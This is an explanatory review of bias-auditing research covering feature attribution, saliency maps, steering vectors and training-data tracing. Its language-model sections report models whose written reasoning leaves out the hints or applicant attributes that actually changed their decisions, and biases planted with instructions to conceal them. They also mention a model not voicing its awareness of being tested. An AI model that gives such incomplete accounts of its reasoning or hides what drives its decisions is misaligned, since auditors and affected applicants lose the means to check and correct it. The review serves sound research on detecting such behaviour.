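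Duplicate information also changes how credit is divided among the inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, proved that under the conditional version, two audits of effectively the same model can give different results if one counts a redundant input separately. Suppose a model selects only men with a degree, half the applicants are men, and half of each sex have degrees. For a man with a degree, sex and degree each get a Shapley value of 0.375. If the data also has a title field, "Mr" or "Ms", which always matches sex, then sex and title each get 0.17 and the degree rises to 0.42. The model's decisions are the same, but sex now seems less than half as important as the degree.

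*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) observed the effect in malware detection software. Adding an exact copy of each input moved about half of the original inputs' credit to the copies, while accuracy stayed the same. With another type of model, some groups of inputs lost more than 80% of their credit. Switching versions does not always solve the problem, because *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that both versions were unstable when correlated inputs had nearly equal effects. A developer can also deliberately build a model so that its explanations look fair.

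### Planted marks in photographs and X-rays

Early results for LIME were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. LIME highlighted the snow, and the number of graduate students who named snow as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 of 27 to 25 after they saw the explanations. In another experiment, the researchers limited simple text classifiers to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But snow is easy to see and obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf or a husky, so the first experiment does not show that LIME would expose a subtler bias.

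In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, erasing what it had learned, and redrew the maps as they went. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains what a model has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

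Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, because their maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without access to the model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

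*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that whether a method passes the original test depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. A method that fails the test may therefore still be useful. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since a map can depend on the model without showing which features the model uses.

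In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanation tools can reveal a spurious correlation that the user doesn't already know about. Using hand X-rays for estimating bone age, they stamped a hospital tag on the images of children who had not reached puberty. A model trained on these images learned to use the tag. The researchers counted a model as biased only if adding the tag to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the tagged class, and as unbiased only if fewer than 10% switched. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background.

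Next, they compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. Their similarity score is near 0 for two unrelated images and 1 for identical ones, and they treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the scores for tagged images. A good method should score high for the biased model and low for the unbiased one, which does not use the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, biased model | Hand X-rays, unbiased model | Dogs, biased model | Dogs, unbiased model |
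|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image. All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model did not. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the false alarm scored higher than the correct detection. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

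The researchers also simulated an auditor who is unaware of the tag and sees only untagged images. They compared the biased model's maps with the unbiased model's and concluded that the differences would not reliably alert anyone. For three of the methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, but an auditor would not normally have an unbiased copy of the model to compare against, and an untagged image has no tag to highlight. A different kind of tool tests whether a concept the auditor names affects the output. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur, and the auditor has to think of the concept first.

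*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more optimistic, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective even when the planted signal is unknown. It also proposed a measure that can compare all types.

### What the newer image experiments found

The false alarms may mean that a map highlights a mark because it stands out, whether or not the model uses it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, they put a faint watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In another, they put it on half of each, so it didn't help distinguish cats from dogs. They left it out of a third.

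The model trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. Its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on both animals. The researchers applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, to all three kinds of model. Every method gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, even for models that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

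The methods also gave conflicting results when Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures looked the same and the models were about as accurate as before. Two methods still gave watermarked areas extra importance, but the version of SHAP and one other now gave them less importance than the same areas without a watermark. An auditor could reach opposite conclusions depending on the method and on a coding convention that has no bearing on bias.

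These results weaken some well-known successes. In 2019, researchers reported that an attribution method had exposed a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues suggest that the method might have highlighted the watermark anyway, but they did not test LIME or Grad-CAM. Every method they tested gave slightly more importance to the watermark when it had been informative. The difference was far too small to notice in a single picture but consistent across thousands.

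Medical researchers have tried to detect consistent biases by pooling many heat maps. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on 10,000 chest X-rays in which they had deliberately linked sex to the disease. The set contained 4,975 images of women with effusion, 4,975 of men without it, and only 25 each of women without it and men with it. A radiologist would struggle to detect this bias in a single heat map, because a model can often recognise sex from features that people cannot see.

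Their method compares the suspect model with one trained to predict sex and one trained to detect the disease on balanced data. It divides each image into regions, ranks them by Grad-CAM importance and takes each region's median rank across the test images. It then calculates the correlation between the suspect model's ranking and the sex predictor's, after removing whatever the balanced model's ranking explains. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. In a similar experiment with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. As the researchers added more of the rare combinations to the chest X-ray training data, the correlation fell towards zero, as it should if the method is measuring the planted bias.

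The same experiment ruled out a simpler test, predicting a patient's sex from a model's internal features. A basic classifier could do this with an AUROC of 0.92 for the suspect model and 0.91 for the balanced model. A model can therefore contain information about sex without relying on it for the diagnosis.

Pooling works here because the auditor already suspects a sex bias. The method needs a sex label for every training image, enough balanced data to train a fair reference model, and roughly aligned images. An auditor with those resources could also compare accuracy between groups on a balanced test set, and that comparison revealed the planted bias too. The pooled maps mainly add information about where in the image the bias comes from. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which locates several such shortcuts in one model, also starts from known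 sensitive attributes.

Accuracy figures are a poor way to detect bias. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test images often contain the same misleading patterns as the training images, so a biased model can still score well. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarised saliency maps over meaningful parts of each image and found a shortcut that barely affected accuracy.

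Another approach is to edit the image and see whether the prediction changes. *RoentMod* (2025) generates altered chest X-rays for this purpose, partly because experts otherwise have to review large numbers of saliency maps by hand. This tests the model's response directly, so it avoids the problem Clark and colleagues found, but the result depends on the quality of the edit. If software that adds a disease to an X-ray also changes the patient's apparent sex, the auditor can't tell which change affected the score.

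Explanations may also be less reliable for some groups than for others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compared the quality of six methods' explanations by gender. It found a significant and sizeable gap in 59% of the combinations of measure, model and dataset for SHAP, and in 57% for LIME. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives one possible reason, which is that LIME has few nearby examples to work from when a person belongs to a small minority. LIME also generates its copies at random, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found it less stable than SHAP.

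### Discrimination that a partial dependence plot misses

Auditors often use partial dependence plots for tabular data such as job applications. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, argue that these plots can easily miss discrimination. A plot can only show the effect of the model's inputs. If the model penalises career breaks but has no field for sex, auditors cannot plot a curve for sex, and the curve for career breaks does not show who took them.

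Mediators, the variables through which a protected attribute affects the outcome, cause a similar problem. If women have had fewer chances to gain experience, a model that rewards experience will pass that disadvantage on, but the plot will show only a reasonable-looking curve that rises with experience. Averaging can also hide opposite effects. If each extra year of age adds two points to a man's score and takes two points from a woman's, and the data has equal numbers of men and women, the plot for age will be flat. Plotting a separate curve for each person would reveal the split.

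The result also depends on the auditor's data. Hansen and Loftus simulated 2,000 job seekers in which 63% of one gender and 23% of the other applied. Age and gender affected experience, and all three affected the chance of an interview. A model that used only experience produced a different curve when trained on the applicants than when trained on all job seekers. An auditor with only the applicants' files would not see this difference. Separate curves for each gender, from a model that also used age and gender, showed differences that the single curve hid.

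Hansen and Loftus conclude that their examples call into question any explanation method that relies only on inputs and outputs. One small simulation cannot support a conclusion that broad. An auditor who knew each applicant's gender could still use black-box access to compare selection rates, whatever the plots showed. But they are right that a smooth, sensible curve is no evidence that a model is fair, and that an auditor needs to know how the data came about to interpret the curve.

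### Attribution size and changed decisions

In August 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* tested whether the size of an attribution can identify the individual decisions that bias has changed. The study trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, on the Adult census records and another on the COMPAS data. In the Adult data, a predicted income above $50,000 stood in for passing a hiring screen. The Adult model received sex, race and whether a person was 40 or over.

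Ranking decisions by the share of total attribution that goes to the protected inputs was worse than random guessing at finding biased decisions in the Adult data, with an AUROC of 0.265 compared with 0.5 for guessing. It failed because it ignores how close each decision was. Sex and race may account for most of the attribution for someone far below the threshold who would be rejected even without them, while a small penalty can change the outcome for someone near the threshold.

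The study's alternative ranks decisions by how many points the score changes when the protected inputs are reset to the privileged group's values. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.963. In one case, a woman scored 28.1 and was rejected, but would have scored 66.3 and advanced with the protected inputs reset. The 5% of decisions with the largest changes included 55% of the people who missed a favourable decision because of the protected inputs, compared with 6% when the same number of decisions were selected by group membership.

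The study defines a biased decision as one that changes when the protected inputs are reset, and it uses the same recalculation to predict which decisions are biased. The 0.963 is therefore less impressive than it looks. An auditor who has rescored everyone already knows which decisions changed and doesn't need to predict them. Ranking decisions by how close they were to the threshold, with no information about bias, had an AUROC of 0.883. The failure of raw attribution is the more useful finding, since it shows that a large attribution doesn't necessarily mean the decision would change.

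For the woman in the example, even the itemised explanation accounted for only 21.5 of the 38 points by which her score had moved. It assigned 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. The explanation comes from a simplified linear model of the scores, not from the audited model that produced the shift.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Some researchers would avoid these problems by using models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few inputs. In the best-known case for this approach, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. She also argued that when the data is a table of meaningful inputs, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

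Research on predicting reoffending supports her view about accuracy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a simple model with only two inputs, a defendant's age and number of past convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. But on X-rays or free text, a weighted sum of pixels or words usually performs much worse than a neural network.

A model that people can read can still be unfair. Dressel and Farid's model did not use race as an input, but among people who did not reoffend, it labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than white defendants.

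The August 2026 study measured how much of a disparity can remain in such a model. Its logistic regression for the Adult data had an impact ratio of 0.078 for women. Reversing every decision that the protected inputs had changed raised the ratio to 0.449, still far below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio for race rose from 0.386 to 0.582. Education and working hours, which the study had classed as legitimate qualifications, were correlated with sex and race and accounted for much of the remaining gap. The model's weights for both were visible, but a reader could not have found that correlation from the weights alone.

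## Experiments on the stated reasons and internal workings of language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give reasons for a decision in plain language. An employer can enter a résumé and a job description, and the model will write a few paragraphs about the applicant's experience before recommending an interview or a rejection. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It looks like an audit trail because it comes before the decision, refers to details in the file and leads to the conclusion step by step. Anyone can read it, and auditors can usually obtain it with only black-box access.

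A language model's stated reasons are also output, and nothing in the way the model produces them guarantees that they include every input that affected the decision. An explanation is faithful if it matches what determined the answer. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish incomplete explanations, which leave out a factor that affected the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. Incomplete explanations are the bigger problem for a bias audit because an employer is unlikely to worry about a bias that the reasons never mention.

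In one example from earlier work, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was 54, intelligent and compassionate, while candidate B was 26, liked helping people and was good at solving problems. When A was a man and B a woman, the model chose A in 26% of trials. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it chose A in 70%. The model's explanations cited the candidates' traits or skills more than 80% of the time and their ages more than 60% of the time, but never their gender.

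### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023. Some of their questions came from BBQ, a set designed to bring out social stereotypes. Each BBQ question describes two people who differ in one characteristic, such as race or disability, and asks something the description does not settle, for example which of two conference speakers knew her material. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Turpin's team found that models often gave the stereotyped answer and justified it without mentioning the characteristic that had influenced it.

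In most later experiments, researchers plant a hint so they know what changed the answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one option, and keep the cases where the answer switches to that option. The score is the share of those cases where the reasoning names the hint as a reason. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought.

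Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted them better than model size did. Hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user averaged 53.9%. These figures depend heavily on how mentions are judged. When Young applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between studies mean little.

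Newer models do not necessarily do better. In tests by Luo and colleagues, two small recent models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, scored 22.5% and 12%. When the researchers told the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed, the scores fell to 1.9% and 0%. Employers who use language models often add a similar instruction to ignore race and gender. The result suggests that such an instruction can remove a factor from a model's stated reasons even when the factor still affects its answer.

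What an auditor can learn also depends on which text they get. Reasoning models write a long draft, often hidden from the user, and then a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the draft referred to the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. The study identified these references by searching for keywords, and a draft can repeat a hint's words without giving the hint as a reason, so the drafts may be less informative than they seem. Outsiders often cannot read the drafts. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what developers make available, reports that OpenAI provides summaries of its models' reasoning and that several of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default.

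*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted how many written reasoning steps affected the model's final answer in 100 examples. Adding a hint at an answer sharply reduced that number, even in the 37 examples where the model would have given that answer anyway.

Developers are more positive about their newest models. Anthropic says the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflects its later behaviour well. That assessment covered matters such as honesty and reckless actions but did not test whether an applicant's race affects a decision. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put into words its awareness of being tested.

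### Hiring decisions that changed with race or gender

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used a less artificial test than hints in exam questions. They gave models real résumés from the information technology sector and changed only the signs of race and gender, such as names. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. In simple tests, these instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero. When the researchers added realistic details, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Deleting everything about diversity from the company description made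 little difference.

When the three commercial models answered only "yes" or "no", the details about Meta produced a racial gap of 6 to 9 points. The gap vanished when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also included the instruction to "only accept candidates in the top 10%".

Karvonen and Marks then used keywords and a language model to search the written reasoning in the conditions with significant gaps, and found no mention of race or gender. Their most direct test used Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants. The decisions on 63 résumés changed when the signs of race or gender were changed, and the reasoning never mentioned either. If these cases are independent, the true rate of such mentions is unlikely to be above 5%. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed at random,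 in which case it was accurate to leave out race and gender, but random changes alone would not explain a 10-point gap.

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to look for race and gender bias. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. A language model reads 30 case files and proposes factors that might matter, from an applicant's religion to the formality of the writing. For each factor, software writes versions of many files with and without the factor, and the audited model decides on both. If the factor has no effect, the decisions that change between versions should favour each version about equally often. The researchers count a factor as an unmentioned bias if the split is too uneven to be explained by chance, after allowing for the number of factors tested, and if the model's reasoning cites the factor in at most 30%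 of the changed decisions.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five had an unmentioned bias towards women, and five towards applicants with names associated with Black Americans. Most of the gaps were 3 to 5 points. The search also found factors that the researchers had not specified. On loan applications, for instance, two models favoured a formal tone, and three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English.

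Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion.

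A model that often mentions race isn't necessarily fairer. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok's admissions responses sometimes treated an applicant's background as a strength, while its lending responses described such details as "noted but irrelevant". The method counts both as mentions, so it can drop a factor that is described as irrelevant but still affects decisions.

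Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B through hidden instructions. The method found 85% of the biases that the model was told to conceal, and got the direction right every time. But it can only find factors that the first language model proposes, and some unmentioned factors may be legitimate. The rewritten files can also differ in unintended ways. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, but some flawed ones may have passed.

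A mention of the applicant's race in a hiring file's reasoning gives an auditor something to investigate, but the absence of one shows very little. Researchers found these biases only by changing the files and comparing the decisions.

Luo and colleagues propose changing a model's decision to fit its stated reasons. They ask the model for a decision and an explanation, delete from the file everything the explanation did not cite as a reason, and ask again without showing the model its first answer. In tests with planted hints, this raised the correlation between how much a factor affected the answer and how often the explanation cited it from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. The method might help an employer make fairer decisions, but it does not explain decisions already made. It also leaves in the file any proxy that the explanation cites as a reason, such as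 a career break.

### How a steering audit works

An auditor with white-box access can change the model's internal activity instead of relying on its written reasons. Each layer of a language model turns every word or part of a word in a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often treat a concept such as gender as a direction in the space of these numbers. Adding such a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations should make the model process a file as if the concept were more strongly present in it.

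*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, by Cyberey, Ji and Evans, uses these vectors to measure bias.

1. The auditor decides what the output should not depend on, such as gender in a credit decision.
2. The auditor runs the model on texts that carry the concept to different degrees. For gender, these are sentences with gendered words and stereotypes. For race, they are texts in African American Language and in the mainstream English of white Americans.
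3. The method subtracts the average activations for neutral texts and weights each text by how strongly the model itself associates it with one group or the other. The difference between the weighted averages gives the direction, and a second set of texts determines which layer to use and how long the vector should be.
4. The auditor removes explicit signs of the attribute from the test files, or makes them neutral, and then removes whatever remains of the concept from the activations.
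5. The auditor adds the vector back in amounts from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.2, and records the output each time.
6. A straight line fitted to the results gives the model's sensitivity, which is the slope of the line.

The intervention in steps 4 and 5 is

h′ = h − [(h − h₀) · u]u + λv

where h is the activation, h₀ the average for neutral texts, u the direction with length 1, v the scaled steering vector and λ the amount added. The term in square brackets measures how far the file already lies along the direction. Subtracting it brings every file to the same neutral point, so λ alone sets the strength of the concept.

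Suppose the model gives an applicant a 45% chance of being a bad credit risk at λ = −1, the masculine end, 40% at 0 and 35% at 1. The slope is −5 points per unit of λ, but the two ends are 10 points apart. A slope is therefore not directly comparable with the gap between men and women in a paired test, which complicates the paper's main comparison.

Cyberey and colleagues tried the method on four simulated tasks. For credit scoring, they used 1,000 applicant profiles. When they stated the applicant's gender in the file, Llama-3.1-8B showed a gap of less than 1 point, but steering gave a slope of about 5 points, with men more likely to be rated a bad risk. On university admissions and medical questions, however, most models showed differences below 1 point on both tests.

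The largest result came from a task in which the only evidence in a trial was a quotation from the defendant. The table gives the effects on conviction rates in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning more convictions for Black defendants. The first test put the quotation in one of the two kinds of English, and the second stated the defendant's race. The last two columns give slopes from two steering vectors, one based on texts in different dialects and the other on texts in which people wrote about their own or another racial identity.

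| Model | Dialect varied | Race stated | Steering, dialect texts | Steering, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, has a gap of less than 3 points when the dialect varies and a steering slope of almost 20. Cyberey and colleagues point out that the black-box results change with the wording, and even change sign for Saul-7B, while steering always gives the same sign. This consistency is an advantage, but the size of the slope is far less stable than its sign. Saul-7B's slope falls by more than three-quarters with the second vector, probably because the two vectors come from different layers and have different scales.

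The two black-box tests may also disagree because they measure different things. A model could treat defendants more leniently when a prompt states that they are Black and more harshly when they speak a certain dialect. Both results would then be accurate and useful to an auditor.

### Whether steering reveals a bias or creates one

A slope shows that the output depends on activity along the direction, but not that any real file would push the activity that far. SHAP has a similar problem when it tests a model on implausible combinations of inputs. The direction may also represent more than the auditor intended. A vector based on dialect could encode informality as well as race, so a model might convict more often because a statement sounds flippant.

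Cyberey and colleagues checked this for gender in credit scoring. They used US baby-name records to group first names by the share of girls among the children given them, then put the names into the profiles without stating gender. If steering reveals a real dependence, more strongly gendered names should produce larger gaps. In the table, a negative number again means men are more likely to be rated a bad risk.

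| Model | Gender stated | Names at least 90% one sex | Names almost entirely one sex | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

The fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed little difference between the tests, although the paper reports its figures inconsistently.

The best evidence for steering comes from Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance. Stating the applicant's gender suggested a bias against women, but steering suggested a bias against men, as did every set of names. For Llama-3.1, the most gendered names also produced a gap close to the steering slope, so real inputs can trigger most of the effect measured by steering.

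But perhaps few inputs do so. Llama-3.1's gap dropped from 4.26 to 1.26 points when the set included all names at least 90% one sex. The added names must have had much less effect, although most people would recognise a 95% female name as a woman's. For many applicants, the steering slope probably overstates how much the model's treatment of gender matters.

The names are also an imperfect check because they suggest age, class and ethnicity as well as gender, so some of the gap that appears to confirm the steering result may have nothing to do with gender. Cyberey and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the scores was explained by each of the other inputs, such as credit history or savings. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, but inserting names changed them by up to 0.07.

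Steering therefore revealed a dependence on gender in credit scoring that some realistic inputs also trigger. Cyberey and colleagues did not run this check on race in the conviction task, where stating that a defendant was Black lowered conviction rates in all four models. The 20-point figure for Saul-7B is a reason to test the model with more varied case files, but it does not show that the model would convict Black defendants 20 points more often.

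### Removing race and gender from a model's activity

Removing a direction supports a stronger conclusion than adding one, provided the audit starts with a disparity that real inputs produced. If the gap closes when the auditor removes the race direction, the model needed that direction to produce the gap. Karvonen and Marks did this with four open models. For race and for gender, they subtracted one group's average activations from the other's on a set of synthetic decision tasks, divided each number by its usual variation and scaled the result to length 1. They then changed every activation in every layer to

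h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

where u is the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. This leaves every applicant halfway between the groups along that direction and changes nothing else.

In the tests with Meta's details, the racial gap had reached 11 points for one model, and the intervention reduced it to nearly zero. In harder settings, the remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The intervention also worked when the résumés had no names and only an alumni group from a historically Black or mostly white college indicated race. The colleges might also differ in prestige, but the intervention used directions taken from unrelated texts about people whose race was stated. Its success here therefore suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

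On a general knowledge test, the intervention lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler version, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan had less success. They reported in 2025 that removing race from two smaller models cut the bias by about half but worked poorly when the wording of the prompts changed.

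Removing the gender direction requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer could do it to a commercial model such as GPT-4o. It also would not correct every bias, because the model could still penalise a proxy for gender such as a career break.

### An auditing agent that searches for planted biases

To steer a model toward a named concept, an auditor must know what to look for. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace tested whether internal tools help when the auditor doesn't know. They used 163 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each with one planted bias in answering medical questions. Some tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on which answer to select, so any reasoning the models wrote came from earlier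 training.

The auditor was another language model, Gemma 4 31B, working as an agent that chose its own next steps. It saw ten of the audited model's answers, three of which involved the group in question, and was told that the model might or might not be biased. It then had 15 turns to ask questions or write its own clinical cases. A third language model compared the auditor's conclusion with the true bias and gave it a score from 1 to 5.

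In some runs, the agent could also use one of three internal tools:

- Honesty steering adds a direction associated with honest statements while the model answers, and shows the answers with and without it.
- The Jacobian lens lists the words that activity in the middle layers makes more likely in the output.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into many separate features, each with a short description in words.

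With black-box access alone, the agent found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three tools helped it on race, but internal tools hindered it on age, where it most needed help. Honesty steering lowered its average score on age by 0.21 points, a small loss on a five-point scale. When the models gave the biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in only 9%. The more often a model's reasoning mentioned the bias, the better the agent did with black-box access, with a correlation of 0.79. Written reasons did not reveal bias in the hiring experiments, but they often did here. How often they do so seems to depend on the bias and the task, and an auditor cannot know this in advance.

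Two of the audits show how the tools could help or mislead the agent. In one, a model had chosen the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. The Jacobian lens listed "Asians" and "ethnicity" next to "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller", and the agent correctly concluded that the model was underdosing. The agent's average score for that model rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In the other, the planted bias was toward treating young patients aggressively. Honesty steering made the model mention lithium, which was not in the case. The agent suspected a habit of prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder, spent one whole audit on that theory, and never tested the patient's age in any audit of that model. Its average score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

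The results depend partly on how the researchers planted the biases. The Jacobian lens showed more of the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that were better at conversation. A naturally occurring bias might be easier or harder to find than any of the planted ones.

These results contradict the claim that white-box access always improves an audit. Extra information can mislead an auditor, especially one with limited time. The results are weaker evidence against the narrower claim by Casper and colleagues that access to a model's internals allows tests that are otherwise impossible. The agent was also not very thorough, using an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had black-box access. An auditor who suspected an age bias could have tested for it without internal tools by giving the model the same case with patients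 of different ages.

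## Experiments that trace a bias back to training data

Changing a patient's age in the input can show that a model treats young and old patients differently, but not which training examples caused the difference. An auditor can look for those examples by searching the data, estimating each example's influence, or retraining the model on different data.

Searching the training data shows what it contains, such as how often "nurse" appears near "she". If the model's behaviour matches the data, that is a correlation, and something else may explain it. An influence estimate calculates how the trained model would have changed if one example had counted for less. This is a claim about cause, but it depends on assumptions about training. An auditor can test such claims directly by retraining, which means removing or changing part of the data, training a new model in the same way, and comparing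 it with the old one.

To show that the data mattered, the auditor has to train several models with the suspect data and several without it, and also try removing an equal amount of randomly chosen data. Otherwise the difference might come from chance or from having less data. Even a well-controlled test shows only the effect of the change the auditor made. Retraining a small model on a company's hiring records can take seconds, but retraining a large language model can take months and cost millions of dollars, so most experiments use small models.

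### Searching the data

Sometimes simply describing the data is enough to explain a bias, as with a healthcare algorithm that its developers trained on patients' costs instead of their illness.

Language models learn from trillions of words, so auditors need software to search and count them. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web text, along with the documents its creators had removed because they contained words on a blocklist. The researchers needed those removed documents to discover that the filter had excluded about 42% of the documents in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in the English of white Americans.

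The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models, released OLMoTrace in 2025. Within seconds, the tool finds passages in the training data that match parts of an OLMo model's answer word for word. A match shows that the phrase was in the data, but it does not show that the model would have answered differently without it. The tool also helps little when a model gives a woman a lower score, because a number or a newly worded assessment may not match any passage.

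Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested whether word counts in the data predict a model's stereotypes. They used pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, so 50% means no overall preference. For the words in each sentence, they also calculated the pointwise mutual information,

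PMI = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

where p(a, b) is how often words a and b appear together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each appears at all. The PMI is above zero when two words appear together more often than chance would predict.

In two models with public training data, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, the preference for a stereotype tended to be stronger when the data favoured the stereotyped wording. This correlation was absent before training and statistically significant from step 2,000 onwards. It held for most types of bias, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. In OLMo 2 1B, the bias score rose most in the first 7% of pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

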